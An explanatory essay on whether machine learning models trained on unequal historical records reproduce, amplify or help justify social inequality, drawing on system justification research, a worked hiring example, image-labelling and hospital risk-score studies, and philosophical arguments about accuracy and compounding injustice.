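# Do machine learning systems trained on unequal outcomes reproduce and justify social inequality?

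## What unequal outcomes are and how people come to justify them

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. A programmer who wants to predict which loan applicants will repay could write the rules by hand. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects records of past borrowers and runs a procedure that searches for a formula to fit them. This formula is called the model, and the records are its training data. A model contains adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple credit score to many billions in the largest systems. During training, the procedure feeds in a record, compares the model's prediction with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. After enough repetitions, the model can produce a prediction, score or ranking for a person who is not in the records.

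A language model is trained on books, web pages and other writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Unlike a credit-scoring model, which outputs a number, a language model can also output reasons.

Machine learning systems train on records from societies in which groups have fared unequally. An outcome is a recorded event in a person's life, such as being hired, being arrested, repaying a loan, or being given or denied a treatment by a hospital. A disparity is a difference between groups in an outcome or in a model's output, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair. Discrimination can produce a disparity, as can differences in age, schooling or place of residence, and often several causes combine. Training fits the model to the record whatever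 the cause, because the record usually includes the outcome but not how it came about.

### Reproduction, amplification and justification

People who worry about machine learning systems trained on unequal outcomes tend to make several claims at once, including that the systems reproduce disparities and that they amplify them. Take a firm whose records show that it hired 30 percent of the men who applied and 20 percent of the women. A model trained on those records reproduces the disparity if it recommends men and women at about those rates. It amplifies the disparity if the gap in its recommendations is larger, for instance if it recommends 35 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. Whether a disparity has grown can depend on how it is measured, so a claim of amplification has to specify the measure. If the model recommends 15 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, the difference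 has halved from ten percentage points to five, but a woman's chance of being recommended is still two thirds of a man's.

People justify an unequal outcome when they hold a belief that makes it look deserved, natural or necessary. For example, they may believe that a firm hires fewer women because women are less suited to the work. A model contributes to justification if its output expresses such a belief or leads people to form one.

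Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A credit score can reproduce a disparity exactly without including any explanation for it. A language model that plays no part in hiring can still produce a paragraph that attributes a firm's hiring record to talent. A model can even reduce a disparity while generating explanations that make the remaining gap look earned.

Research on language technology has not always kept such claims separate. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and sorted the harms into allocational ones, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, and representational ones, where it demeans a group or fails to recognize that the group exists. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. About one paper in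 six named both an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocational one. For stereotyping, the distant harm was usually an imagined effect on résumé filtering. Many of these papers used the imagined effect to justify what they studied, even where nobody had measured it. The survey stops in May 2020, and researchers have since audited many systems directly, but it is still easy to assume that a representational harm leads to an allocational one.

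### The proposed loop

The larger worry is that models trained on unequal records help produce the next set of unequal records. This would be a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data or the people that later models learn from. The loop has four links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Records to model | The model picks up a disparity from its training data | The same measurement taken on the data and on the model, ideally with retraining on altered data |
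| Model to output | The disparity appears in the decisions, rankings, pictures or text that people receive | Tests of the working system, such as a counterfactual audit, which changes only a sign of group membership (a name, for example) and compares the outputs |
| Output to people | People who receive the output believe or decide differently | An experiment that gives some people the output and others a comparison |
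| People to new records | The changed beliefs or decisions alter the data that a later model learns from | Records followed over time, with a comparison group or place where no model operated |

Some routes are shorter. Text from one model can go straight into the training data of another, with no change of mind in between.

Direct evidence of a closed loop would follow one system through four steps: the records contain a disparity, the model reproduces it, people act differently because of the model's output, and later records are more unequal than they would have been without the model. Studies of hiring software, image search and policing might each confirm one step, but even if every step were confirmed in a different setting, the full loop might not occur in any of them. The last step is the hardest to show, because societies produced unequal records for centuries before anyone trained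 a model on them.

The loop's effect depends on how strongly it feeds disparity back. In the simplest case, each trip round the loop returns a fixed fraction *g* of the extra disparity that went in. An initial push of size *x* then adds *gx* on the next round, *g*²*x* on the round after that, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total settles at *x*/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 1 or more, the disparity keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The fraction *g* is the product of the fractions that the four links pass on. With invented figures of 90, 90, 20 and 30 percent, *g* is about 0.05, and the loop adds only about 5 percent to the original push. Real processes are rarely this simple, but the arithmetic shows why a strong effect inside the model is weak evidence of a strong loop if people mostly ignore the output.

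### Why people accept unequal arrangements

How much weight people give that output depends partly on how they already explain inequality, which social psychologists have studied for decades. The best-known account begins with stereotypes. Older theories held that a person adopts a stereotype to defend his own position (as when a rich man considers the poor lazy) or his group's treatment of outsiders. *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (Jost and Banaji, 1994) points to two facts that fit neither explanation well. Members of low-status groups often hold negative stereotypes of their own group, and groups in very different positions often share the same stereotypes. The paper cites a 1982 study by Triandis and colleagues in which white, black and Hispanic Americans did not differ in their stereotypes of one another. If stereotypes served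 the interests of the people who hold them, they should differ between groups whose interests differ.

Jost and Banaji therefore proposed a third process, system justification, by which people come to see existing social arrangements as legitimate "even at the expense of personal and group interest". In their account, people observe who holds which role or rank and explain it with stereotypes, crediting each group with traits that would account for its place. They use an older term, false consciousness, for such beliefs when they go against the believer's own interest and help keep the believer's group disadvantaged. They also thought that system justification might happen without people being aware of it.

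*A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2018) extends the theory from stereotypes to judgements of fairness and deservingness, and to political and religious ideologies. The 1994 version attributed stereotypes to information processing in an ideological environment and contrasted this with individual motivation, but later versions put a motive at the centre. People want to feel safe, reduce uncertainty and get on with others in their society, and believing the system is fair helps satisfy all three wants. Jost calls this "the tendency to justify what exists" in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, a summary for the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology (ISSEP).

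Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto developed social dominance theory at about the same time. In *Social Dominance Orientation*, Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues (1994) argue that societies keep down conflict between groups by building consensus around ideologies that rank one group above another. They call these ideologies legitimizing myths, though they don't use "myth" to mean false. A legitimizing myth is any widely shared explanation of how the world is that also indicates who should get what, including jobs, government posts and prison terms. Some myths enhance hierarchy, such as racism, social Darwinism and, more contentiously, meritocracy, the belief that wealth already goes to those who deserve it. Others, such as the idea of universal human rights, reduce hierarchy. People differ in how much they want their own group to stand above others, a trait called social dominance orientation,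 and those who score higher on it tend to endorse the hierarchy-enhancing myths.

Both theories hold that unequal societies depend on shared explanations for their inequality, but they differ on how low-status people respond. Under social dominance theory, one would expect them to reject a system that disfavours them. Jost and his colleagues came to expect that low-status people would sometimes defend the system more than anyone else.

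Language is one of the main ways people spread these explanations. Blodgett and colleagues give an example from sociolinguistics. Europeans who described the speech of non-white peoples as deficient used that description to help justify colonial rule, and similar descriptions still support racial hierarchies. A system that writes text for many readers could spread legitimizing myths in the same way, whichever theory of their origin is right.

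### The Blarks and the Orps

Larisa Hussak and Andrei Cimpian, psychologists at the University of Illinois, offered a simpler account, which doesn't assume that people want to feel better about society. People explain most things quickly, using whatever comes to mind first. That tends to be inherent facts, or facts about the thing itself, rather than facts about its history or surroundings. *What's the psychology behind the belief that the world is fair* (Hussak, 2015) gives the example of orange juice. When asked why people drink it at breakfast, most of us think of vitamin C and not of the events that made it a custom. When people explain a gap between groups in the same way, they first think that the richer group is cleverer or works harder, which makes its wealth seem fair.

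To test this, the researchers invented inequalities that nobody had a reason to feel anxious about. Children and adults heard, for example, that on Planet Teeku the Blarks have much more money than the Orps. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Hussak explains that children aged four to eight rated inherent explanations for each disparity (the Blarks are smarter) and outside ones (a war long ago), then judged how fair the disparity was and how much they liked each group. Young children were useful to test because they are less likely than adults to worry about their own place in society.

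Both age groups preferred the inherent explanations. Hussak reports that when the children gave their own explanations, they were almost twice as likely to say that the Blarks were more intelligent, worked harder or were "just better" as to mention neighbourhood, family or history. The more strongly participants favoured inherent explanations, the fairer they thought the disparity was. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Easy explanations for life's inequities lead to support for the status quo* adds that these participants were also more likely to see the disparities in their own society as fair.

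This correlation could run in either direction, since someone who already believes the world is fair might look for traits that fit that belief. So the researchers also supplied an explanation themselves. When they told children that the Blarks had more money because they lived in a town with much better jobs, the children were far less likely to call the gap fair. This is the strongest piece of evidence because the explanation came first and the children's judgement changed with it.

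The Blarks live on an invented planet and nobody knows why they are rich, so a child who guesses that they work harder has made no mistake. The experiment measures which explanation comes first, not whether people misjudge real societies. Cimpian also mentions "huge individual differences" around the overall tendency. The claims for the account became more modest between the thesis and the journal version. Hussak's *An early-emerging explanatory heuristic underlies the tendency to defend the status quo* (2015), a master's thesis reporting four studies, proposes an "alternative origin" for support of the status quo, while Hussak and Cimpian's journal version, *An early-emerging explanatory heuristic promotes support for the status quo* (2015), calls the account "complementary" to the motivational one. The more modest claim seems right, because the planet experiments show that people can justify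 inequality without a motive but leave open how often they have one.

*The inherence bias in preschoolers' explanations for achievement differences* replicates and extends earlier findings that preschool children overuse inherent traits to explain why some classmates do better than others. A structural explanation, which accounts for a group's position by institutions, laws, history or unequal opportunity, does not always undo the effect of this habit on attitudes. In *Structural explanations for inequality reduce children's biases and promote rectification*, researchers gave 206 children, about seven and a half years old on average, one of three accounts of an inequality. In the first, the high-status group had created it; in the second, a third party had; the third mentioned no structural cause. Only the first account reduced the children's bias. An outside cause may therefore make a gap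 look less fair, as it did in the Planet Teeku study, without changing how children regard the disadvantaged group.

In machine learning, the explanation given for a disparity may therefore matter as much as the disparity itself. Researchers have since asked language models similar attribution questions, and others have tested whether unbalanced image-search results change what people believe.

### Does inequality itself make people defend the system?

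In a stronger version of system justification theory, inequality would reinforce itself even without machine learning. If seeing more inequality made people more eager to believe the system is fair, they would object less as inequality grew, and it would grow further. The reasoning comes from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who want to think society is just, but see how unequal it is, can ease the discomfort by deciding that the inequality is deserved. By this reasoning, disadvantaged people would feel the most discomfort and so justify the inequality most.

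Trump and White (2018), in *Does Inequality Beget Inequality*, tested this in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,020 Americans. Everyone saw an accurate graph of the US Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, from 1968 to 2010. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a version whose vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, which made the rise look nearly flat, while the others saw a version with a shortened axis, which made the same rise look steep. Each participant then answered one of three sets of questions: a general system justification scale with items such as "Everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness", a set on confidence in institutions like Congress and the banks, or a scale on the fairness of the economic system.

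The steep graph changed what people believed about inequality but did not make them defend the system more. Of those who saw it, 66 percent agreed that US income inequality had increased dramatically, against 40 percent of those who saw the flat one. With each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the steep graph changed confidence in institutions by −0.01 and economic system justification by −0.02, neither statistically significant. General system justification fell by 0.03, a small but significant change in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Poorer participants did not consistently react with more justification than richer ones, since the interaction with income had opposite signs on the general and economic scales. Two smaller studies, whose variations included a different inequality treatment and an additional measure, gave the same null result.

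Trump and White designed the main study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so a large effect of this kind of information is unlikely. Smaller effects remain possible, and, as Trump and White acknowledge, seeing a graph is a milder experience than losing a job or living in a poor district. Critics of the test also point out that the theory predicts motivated defence only of inequalities a person would at first consider unjust, and some participants may never have considered a rising Gini coefficient unjust. Even so, if seeing a wider gap does not by itself make people justify it, a model that merely displays a disparity may not do so either. The explanations that accompany the display would then be a more promising place to look for an effect.

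Survey evidence is mixed on whether disadvantaged people justify the social system more than advantaged people do. Jost and colleagues found support for this pattern across five studies in 2003, and Henry and Saul found further support in 2006 among disadvantaged children in Bolivia. Mark Brandt found little sign of it in 2013, in a much larger analysis of survey samples from more than 50 countries and decades of American data. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance*, a set of studies from 2013, found that low-status Americans were more dissatisfied with the system than high-status Americans and readier to notice where it fell short of its ideals.

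One difficulty is deciding what counts as defending the system. A New Zealand study by Sengupta and colleagues found that Māori trusted the government less than citizens of European descent did, yet saw relations between ethnic groups as fairer. *Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status as Sources of Status-Legitimacy Effect* (Buchel, Luijkx and Achterberg, 2021) looks only at pay. It uses surveys that asked almost 50,000 people in 28 countries what government ministers, chief executives, shop assistants and unskilled workers earn, and what they should earn. The ratio between the pay a respondent thinks the high and low occupations deserve shows how much inequality that respondent accepts.

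On average, people with higher status accepted more inequality, as self-interest would predict. In the fullest model, moving from the bottom to the top of a ten-step ladder of self-rated status was associated with an accepted pay ratio about 31 percent higher. The results fit the theory better when Buchel and colleagues considered context. Among people who perceived larger pay gaps, family income made less difference to how much inequality they accepted. This weakening appeared only in countries with above-average inequality, and it appeared for the pay of ministers but not of chief executives. Buchel and colleagues interpret this as support for the original theory, but it is partial support at most, since a weaker link between income and acceptance does not mean that the poor accept more inequality than the rich.

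In their data, respondents whose estimate of the actual pay ratio was 10 percent higher than their compatriots' also put the deserved ratio between 4 and 5 percent higher. Perhaps people base their sense of what is right on what they think is normal. But a survey cannot rule out the reverse, that their sense of what is right shapes their estimates of actual pay. Trump and White's experiment changed people's beliefs about inequality but found no rise in their sense that the system was fair.

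Valdes's doctoral thesis, *Across borders and time* (2025), largely supports the view that people justify the social system out of self-interest and group interest. In China and the United States, people who placed themselves higher in society justified the system more, and data from 42 countries largely favoured the same explanation. Around New Zealand's 2023 election, support for the system generally depended on whether people's side had won or lost. The exceptions to this pattern of self-interest tend to involve threat or a sense that nothing will change. Valdes also tested a rival theory, set out in *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory*, which traces low-status people's support for the system to their social identities, including hopes for the future. Among disadvantaged people on the losing side, feeling that the system was under threat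 explained continued support better than optimism did. PsyPost's *Social dominance orientation emerges in early childhood independent of parental socialization* reports that, among children randomly placed in a high- or low-status group, those most inclined to endorse hierarchy were low-status children who believed their position was stable.

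## How a model learns inequality from past records, and whether accuracy justifies it

Training a model to make small prediction errors is enough for it to repeat the inequality in past records, without the motive or mental habit that people may need to justify inequality.

Consider a set of job applicants whose records are identical, with the same schooling, the same experience and so on. A model has no way to tell them apart, so it must give them all the same prediction, *q*. Suppose managers hired a fraction *p* of them, and the developers count a hire as 1 and a rejection as 0. If the developers measure error as the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, the average error for these applicants is

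*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The prediction with the lowest error is therefore the rate at which managers hired such people in the past, whatever their reasons. The same prediction also minimizes log loss, another common measure of error. If managers hired two groups at different rates, and anything in the inputs separates the groups, giving them different predictions produces the lowest error.

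### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. Managers hired 80 percent of the qualified applicants in group A, 40 percent of those in group B, and nobody unqualified. A model trained on these decisions that receives each applicant's qualification and group will predict a hiring probability of 0.8 for qualified members of A, 0.4 for qualified members of B, and 0 for everyone else. These predictions are exactly right as forecasts of what the managers would do.

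The size of the disparity in the output then depends on the other inputs and on how the firm turns predictions into recommendations.

| Inputs | Rule for recommending | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers' own decisions | None | 400 | 200 |
| Qualification and group | Everyone above 0.5 | 500 | 0 |
| Qualification and group | The 600 highest predictions | 500 | 100 |
| Qualification and group | Random draw, using each prediction as the chance | 400 | 200 |
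| Qualification and postcode | Everyone above 0.5 | 450 | 50 |
| Qualification only | Everyone above 0.5 | 500 | 500 |

A cut-off of 0.5 amplifies the two-to-one disparity into the complete exclusion of one group. The random draw reproduces the disparity, keeping the ratio at two to one on average. Without any group signal, the model predicts 0.6 for every qualified applicant and the gap disappears.

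The postcode row shows why deleting the group column may achieve little. In this hypothetical case, 90 percent of group A lives north of a river and 90 percent of group B lives south of it. Managers hired 76 percent of qualified northerners and 44 percent of qualified southerners, so a cut-off of 0.5 admits the northerners and rejects the southerners. Postcode acts as a proxy for group, and group A's selection rate is nine times group B's.

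Training leads the model to use group because doing so lowers the error. Among qualified applicants, the average squared error is 0.24 without group and 0.20 with it. With the cut-off, the model that uses group matches the managers' decisions for 85 percent of all 2,000 applicants, compared with 80 percent for the model that ignores it. But the model that uses group correctly identifies whether an applicant was qualified in 75 percent of cases, while the other model does so in all of them. A developer who tested both models against the hiring record would choose the one that is worse at finding qualified people.

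The example assumes that the firm has a trustworthy record of who is qualified, separate from the managers' decisions. Most firms don't have one, and without it nobody could compute the 75 percent.

### Amplification in image labelling

In an early measurement of amplification, *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. The model scored combinations of labels, so "cooking" could make "woman" more likely. Women were the cooks in 67 percent of the training images of cooking, but the model labelled the cook a woman in 84 percent of new images of cooking.

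Gender shares changed more for some other activities. Men made up 40 percent of the people serving in the training images but 12 percent in the model's labels, and the model labelled every person tuning something as a man. On average, though, the effect was small. Across 212 activities, the share of the favoured gender rose by 5 percentage points, and only about 46 percent of the activities showed any amplification. A second model, which labelled 66 kinds of object, showed an average rise of 3.6 points, with amplification for about two thirds of the objects. Both models showed a larger rise where the training data were already lopsided. For labels with more than 70 percent of one gender, the rise was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects.

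Zhao and colleagues explain the basic mechanism with a simpler case, in which a model trained only to be right as often as possible, with little other evidence, always predicts the more common label. The 0.5 cut-off in the hiring example works the same way. A clear photograph of a man cooking gives the model better evidence than the usual sex of cooks does, which may be why many activities showed no amplification. Zhao and colleagues got this result from one type of model, built on the image recognition of the time, and they leave open whether other types amplify more or less.

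They also tested a correction, which adjusted the labels across the whole test set until each activity's gender ratio was within 5 points of its training ratio, as far as possible. It cut amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects, and accuracy barely changed (from 24.14 to 24.01 percent for activities). This suggests that much of the amplification did not improve accuracy. But the correction was designed to reproduce the training ratios, not to equalize them, so if the training photographs overstate how many cooks are women, a perfectly corrected model will too.

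### Labels, targets, proxies and missing data

The problem in the hiring example came from the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. These were managers' decisions, which understated how many members of group B could do the job. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes a similar case in which an employer trains a model on performance reviews by managers who underrate women and minority staff. Arrest records raise the same problem. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes two hypothetical groups that reoffend equally often, but the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same crime. A model trained on their arrest records will rate that group as more dangerous.

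A badly chosen target is a different problem, because the records may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. For example, a hospital may want to know who is ill but have data on whose care was expensive. Inputs that act as proxies for group membership, such as postcode, do no harm by themselves, but they let the model reproduce the distortion in a label or target for the group it affects.

Data may also be missing. Hellman's example is face recognition software that works worse on black faces, which critics attribute to training images that include few of them. Sometimes the outcomes are missing, since a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

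These faults need different treatment. More photographs of the missing faces should help the face recognition software, whereas ten times as many biased performance reviews would only make the model reproduce the bias more consistently. Adding inputs can even make predictions of risk worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. He is therefore less likely than the other person to offend again but more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will use his neighbourhood to raise his risk score.

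Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule, with a proof that assumes the prediction is linear in the feature. If, with the other inputs held fixed, a feature rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. The same holds if the feature has no remaining relation to the true outcome, as with group membership in the hiring example.

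But someone has to know, or assume, how the feature relates to an outcome that nobody recorded. When the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a US county, they had to simulate the offending. Leaving out neighbourhood helped under some assumptions and hurt under others. They also proved that more information generally helps if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random, independent error. When the errors follow a pattern, more information can hurt.

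### Health spending as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. They had unusually good access to its inputs, its scores and what later happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the hospital treated that figure as a measure of need.

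The software did well at the task it was built for, predicting the cost of care. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, for instance $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses could mislead, since a patient must see a doctor to get one, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

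The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. A better cost model would not have helped because, given that difference, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

To estimate the damage, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also used the hospital's data to train new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors made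 the final decision on many patients but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a trial version with a target that combined health and cost removed 84 percent of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. The model had therefore reproduced the disparity from the spending records. The case is less typical in another way, because the hospital happened to also have a better measure of what it cared about. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later used such records to test a method for detecting a distorted target from a small sample of 1,024 patients. The method compares candidate targets, so it needs at least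 one that is better than the rest.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to compare models trained only to predict cost. A model with 128 inputs about current health found more of the patients who would have three or more chronic diseases the next year than a model with 150 inputs that included past spending and demographics. The smaller model also selected more Black patients at every programme size, so racial equality improved along with accuracy about illness, though accuracy about cost did not.

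### The case for accuracy

The points above do not address the hardest case, in which the record is correct and the groups really do differ. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, bad schools might have left only 250 members of group B qualified, compared with 500 in group A. If a firm with 750 vacancies hired exactly the qualified people, its records would show a two-to-one disparity, and a model trained on them would correctly predict the same disparity next year.

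Defenders of accuracy can make two arguments for such a model. First, as Eidelson (2021) points out in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, anyone who believes that groups have had unequal opportunities should expect accurate predictions to reflect the results. If a model predicted equal outcomes anyway, either the model would be distorted or the disadvantage would have been slight. Second, the alternative to a model is usually a person, and Mayson (2019) judges in *Bias In, Bias Out* that algorithmic prediction is often more accurate than human prediction.

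Ignoring a real difference also does harm. If the firm must hire 375 people from each group, it turns away 125 qualified members of group A and hires 125 people from group B who can't do the job. The rule may harm the people it was meant to help. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2024) records the objection that approving a loan the borrower cannot repay may leave that borrower in default. Similarly, if one group has twice the rate of a disease and a clinic with limited places screens equal shares of both groups, it will miss cases in the group that is more often ill. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) that popular mathematical fairness rules often make marginalized groups worse off and can leave every group worse off.

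This is a strong argument against equalizing numbers without considering the consequences, and it is strongest when people predicted to need help receive it. Accurate medical screening directs care towards the disadvantaged group. The argument does not automatically carry over to hiring and lending, where accurately predicting the effects of disadvantage directs jobs and money away from that group.

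People often describe the choice between fairness and performance as a trade-off. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats a decision-maker's goal and fairness as two objectives and studies the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which neither objective can improve without loss to the other. The frontier is useful for finding how much performance a fairer rule gives up, provided that the measure of performance is the right one. In the first version of the hiring example, dropping the group signal lowered accuracy against the managers' record by five points but raised accuracy about qualification by twenty-five points. Someone who had only the managers' record would have wrongly concluded that the fairer rule performed worse.

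A decision based on a correct prediction can still be a bad one. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He is writing about fairness statistics, but his point seems to apply to accuracy as well. A college that correctly predicts a student will fail a course could reject her or give her a tutor.

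### What the records can show

People often disagree about whether a recorded gap is real. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, made this disagreement precise by separating three things that people tend to confuse. The construct space contains the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what an institution can record, such as a score on a perseverance questionnaire. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission to a college.

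Nobody can inspect the construct space, so any claim to fairness rests on an assumption about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the real similarities and differences between people, apart from a small error. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a large recorded gap must come from the way society observed them. Friedler and colleagues give the example of the SAT, an American admissions test. Research found that its verbal questions worked differently for African American students.

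Each assumption supports a different policy. If the records are faithful, a college is fair when it treats applicants with similar records similarly. If the groups are equal, it avoids discrimination by giving them similar outcomes. Either policy does harm if its assumption is wrong. For example, a college that equalizes outcomes when the groups differ gives worse decisions to the better-prepared group than to less prepared members of the other, which Friedler and colleagues also call discriminatory.

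The argument shows that predictive accuracy does not prove fairness, because developers measure accuracy in the observed space (the recorded data), while fairness concerns the construct space (the qualities those data are meant to represent). It does not show that an accurate model is unfair, and it leaves the reader to choose between two extreme assumptions. As Friedler and colleagues allow, groups may truly differ while the records exaggerate the difference. The construct can also sometimes be at least partly observed. In the hospital case, blood tests measured need better than spending did and settled much of the question.

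"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. A college might accept that applicants from poor districts are less prepared today, yet decide to treat the groups as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but no measurement of preparedness could refute the moral one. According to Lam, people who attribute disparities to behaviour and ability tend to want models that ignore group membership, while those who attribute them to circumstances tend to want models that correct for it.

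### Accurate records of injustice

Hellman goes beyond the dispute about measurement by distinguishing two effects of injustice. It can make data inaccurate, as with the biased performance reviews. It can also make people poorer, sicker or less skilled, and accurate data will reflect these disadvantages. Better data collection will reduce only the inaccuracy.

Hellman's central case is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. The insurer has made no error, but it uses the wrong done to her as a reason to charge more, and it worsens the effects of that wrong by adding a financial loss. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She extends the idea to actors who rely on the direct effects of a wrong, such as an employer who rejects Aliyah because an unjustly underfunded school left her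 without the skills for the job.

Using different data may not solve the problem. Hellman imagines Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. To avoid using salary, a lender trains a model that relies on credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination may well have damaged all of these too, so the model would still penalize him for the same wrong.

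Hellman holds that compounding injustice is one reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. She thinks this reason is strong enough that the insurer should not charge Amy more, though a law may be necessary because an insurer that acts alone could lose customers to its rivals. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the principle might help only candidates who fall just short. The principle therefore implies that accuracy alone does not settle whether an action is justified, but it gives little guidance on how much accuracy to give up.

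Hellman considers two objections. The first is that misfortune seems to matter as well as injustice. If a man grew up among criminals and nobody was to blame, it may still seem wrong to count his family against him at a parole hearing. Hellman leaves this open. The second is that a lender can't know whether injustice caused a particular correlation. She replies that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against using the correlation is stronger when injustice is the more likely cause. This seems right for a single decision, but it makes her principle depend on the same disputed causal questions that separate the two assumptions about records.

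Eidelson shares her view that accuracy is no defence, but he locates the wrong in the future effects of inequality that follows lines of race or sex. When a visible trait is correlated with disadvantage, employers use it as a shortcut, and people who expect to lose out have less reason to invest in skills. Poor outcomes also cluster in the same neighbourhoods and families. Selection by merit perpetuates this pattern, and he says it does so more than procedures that track merit less closely. His objection would hold even if an employer knew exactly which candidates would perform best and picked them.

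Eidelson's argument concerns future effects, so it does not need to establish who wronged whom. This is an advantage over Hellman's argument when a disparity has many causes. But it depends on the empirical claim that another lopsided set of hires makes society measurably worse, which could be hard to show for one small firm. It also applies less readily to a person whose bad luck fits no social pattern. Hellman's principle would cover a man whose insurer charged him more because of an injury from a single assault, but Eidelson's argument might not.

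### Merit and structural explanation

The firm that hired exactly the 750 qualified people would pass a common test of fairness called predictive parity, which requires that the people selected from each group have the same average merit. It would pass because everyone it selected is qualified. Kasy and Abebe (2020) prove the general point in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They define merit as whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity. If merit is a yes-or-no matter, and an employer predicts it perfectly and hires whoever is profitable, predictive parity holds. It can be violated only if the employer departs from profit-seeking, measures merit incorrectly or predicts it imperfectly.

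Such a test therefore gives no grounds for criticizing the employer's goal or whatever made merit unequal in the first place. Kasy and Abebe add that the test covers only the people inside one system, so it leaves out policies that might offset inequality elsewhere, and that it ignores inequality within each group. They would rather ask how an algorithm changes inequality in the whole population, and who gets to choose its goal. The hospital software shows why the choice of goal matters. Its scores predicted spending about equally well for both races, but spending was the wrong thing to predict.

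Kasy and Abebe's argument succeeds as a claim about what a fairness test can justify, but it doesn't prove that merit is irrelevant. Patients, for example, have an interest in their surgeon's skill beyond its effect on the hospital's profits. Kasy and Abebe also exempt some notions of fairness from their criticism, including disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups without considering merit.

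A model that ranks applicants by predicted success may put group A near the top without giving a reason, and readers may attribute the gap to talent or effort, as Hussak and Cimpian's participants tended to do. Techniques that explain models could encourage this, because they usually report which inputs most affected the prediction. "The model scored her low because she lacks experience" may accurately describe the calculation, but it can sound like a description of what she deserves.

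Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, therefore argue that some outputs also need a structural explanation. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it. Her original and thoughtful exam does not fully explain her grade, since ten such exams would still have earned only one A. The explanation has to include the grading rule and how the other students did. They also use Sally Haslanger's three answers to why women earn less than men: women are less able, they choose children over careers, or institutions and norms limit their options. Any of the three could accompany the same accurate salary prediction.

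An ordinary explanation of the hospital software's output would be that a patient's score was low because her past costs were low. Smart and Kasirzadeh would also explain why her costs were low. A sensible hospital would then respond differently, because low costs would look like a possible sign of unmet need rather than good health.

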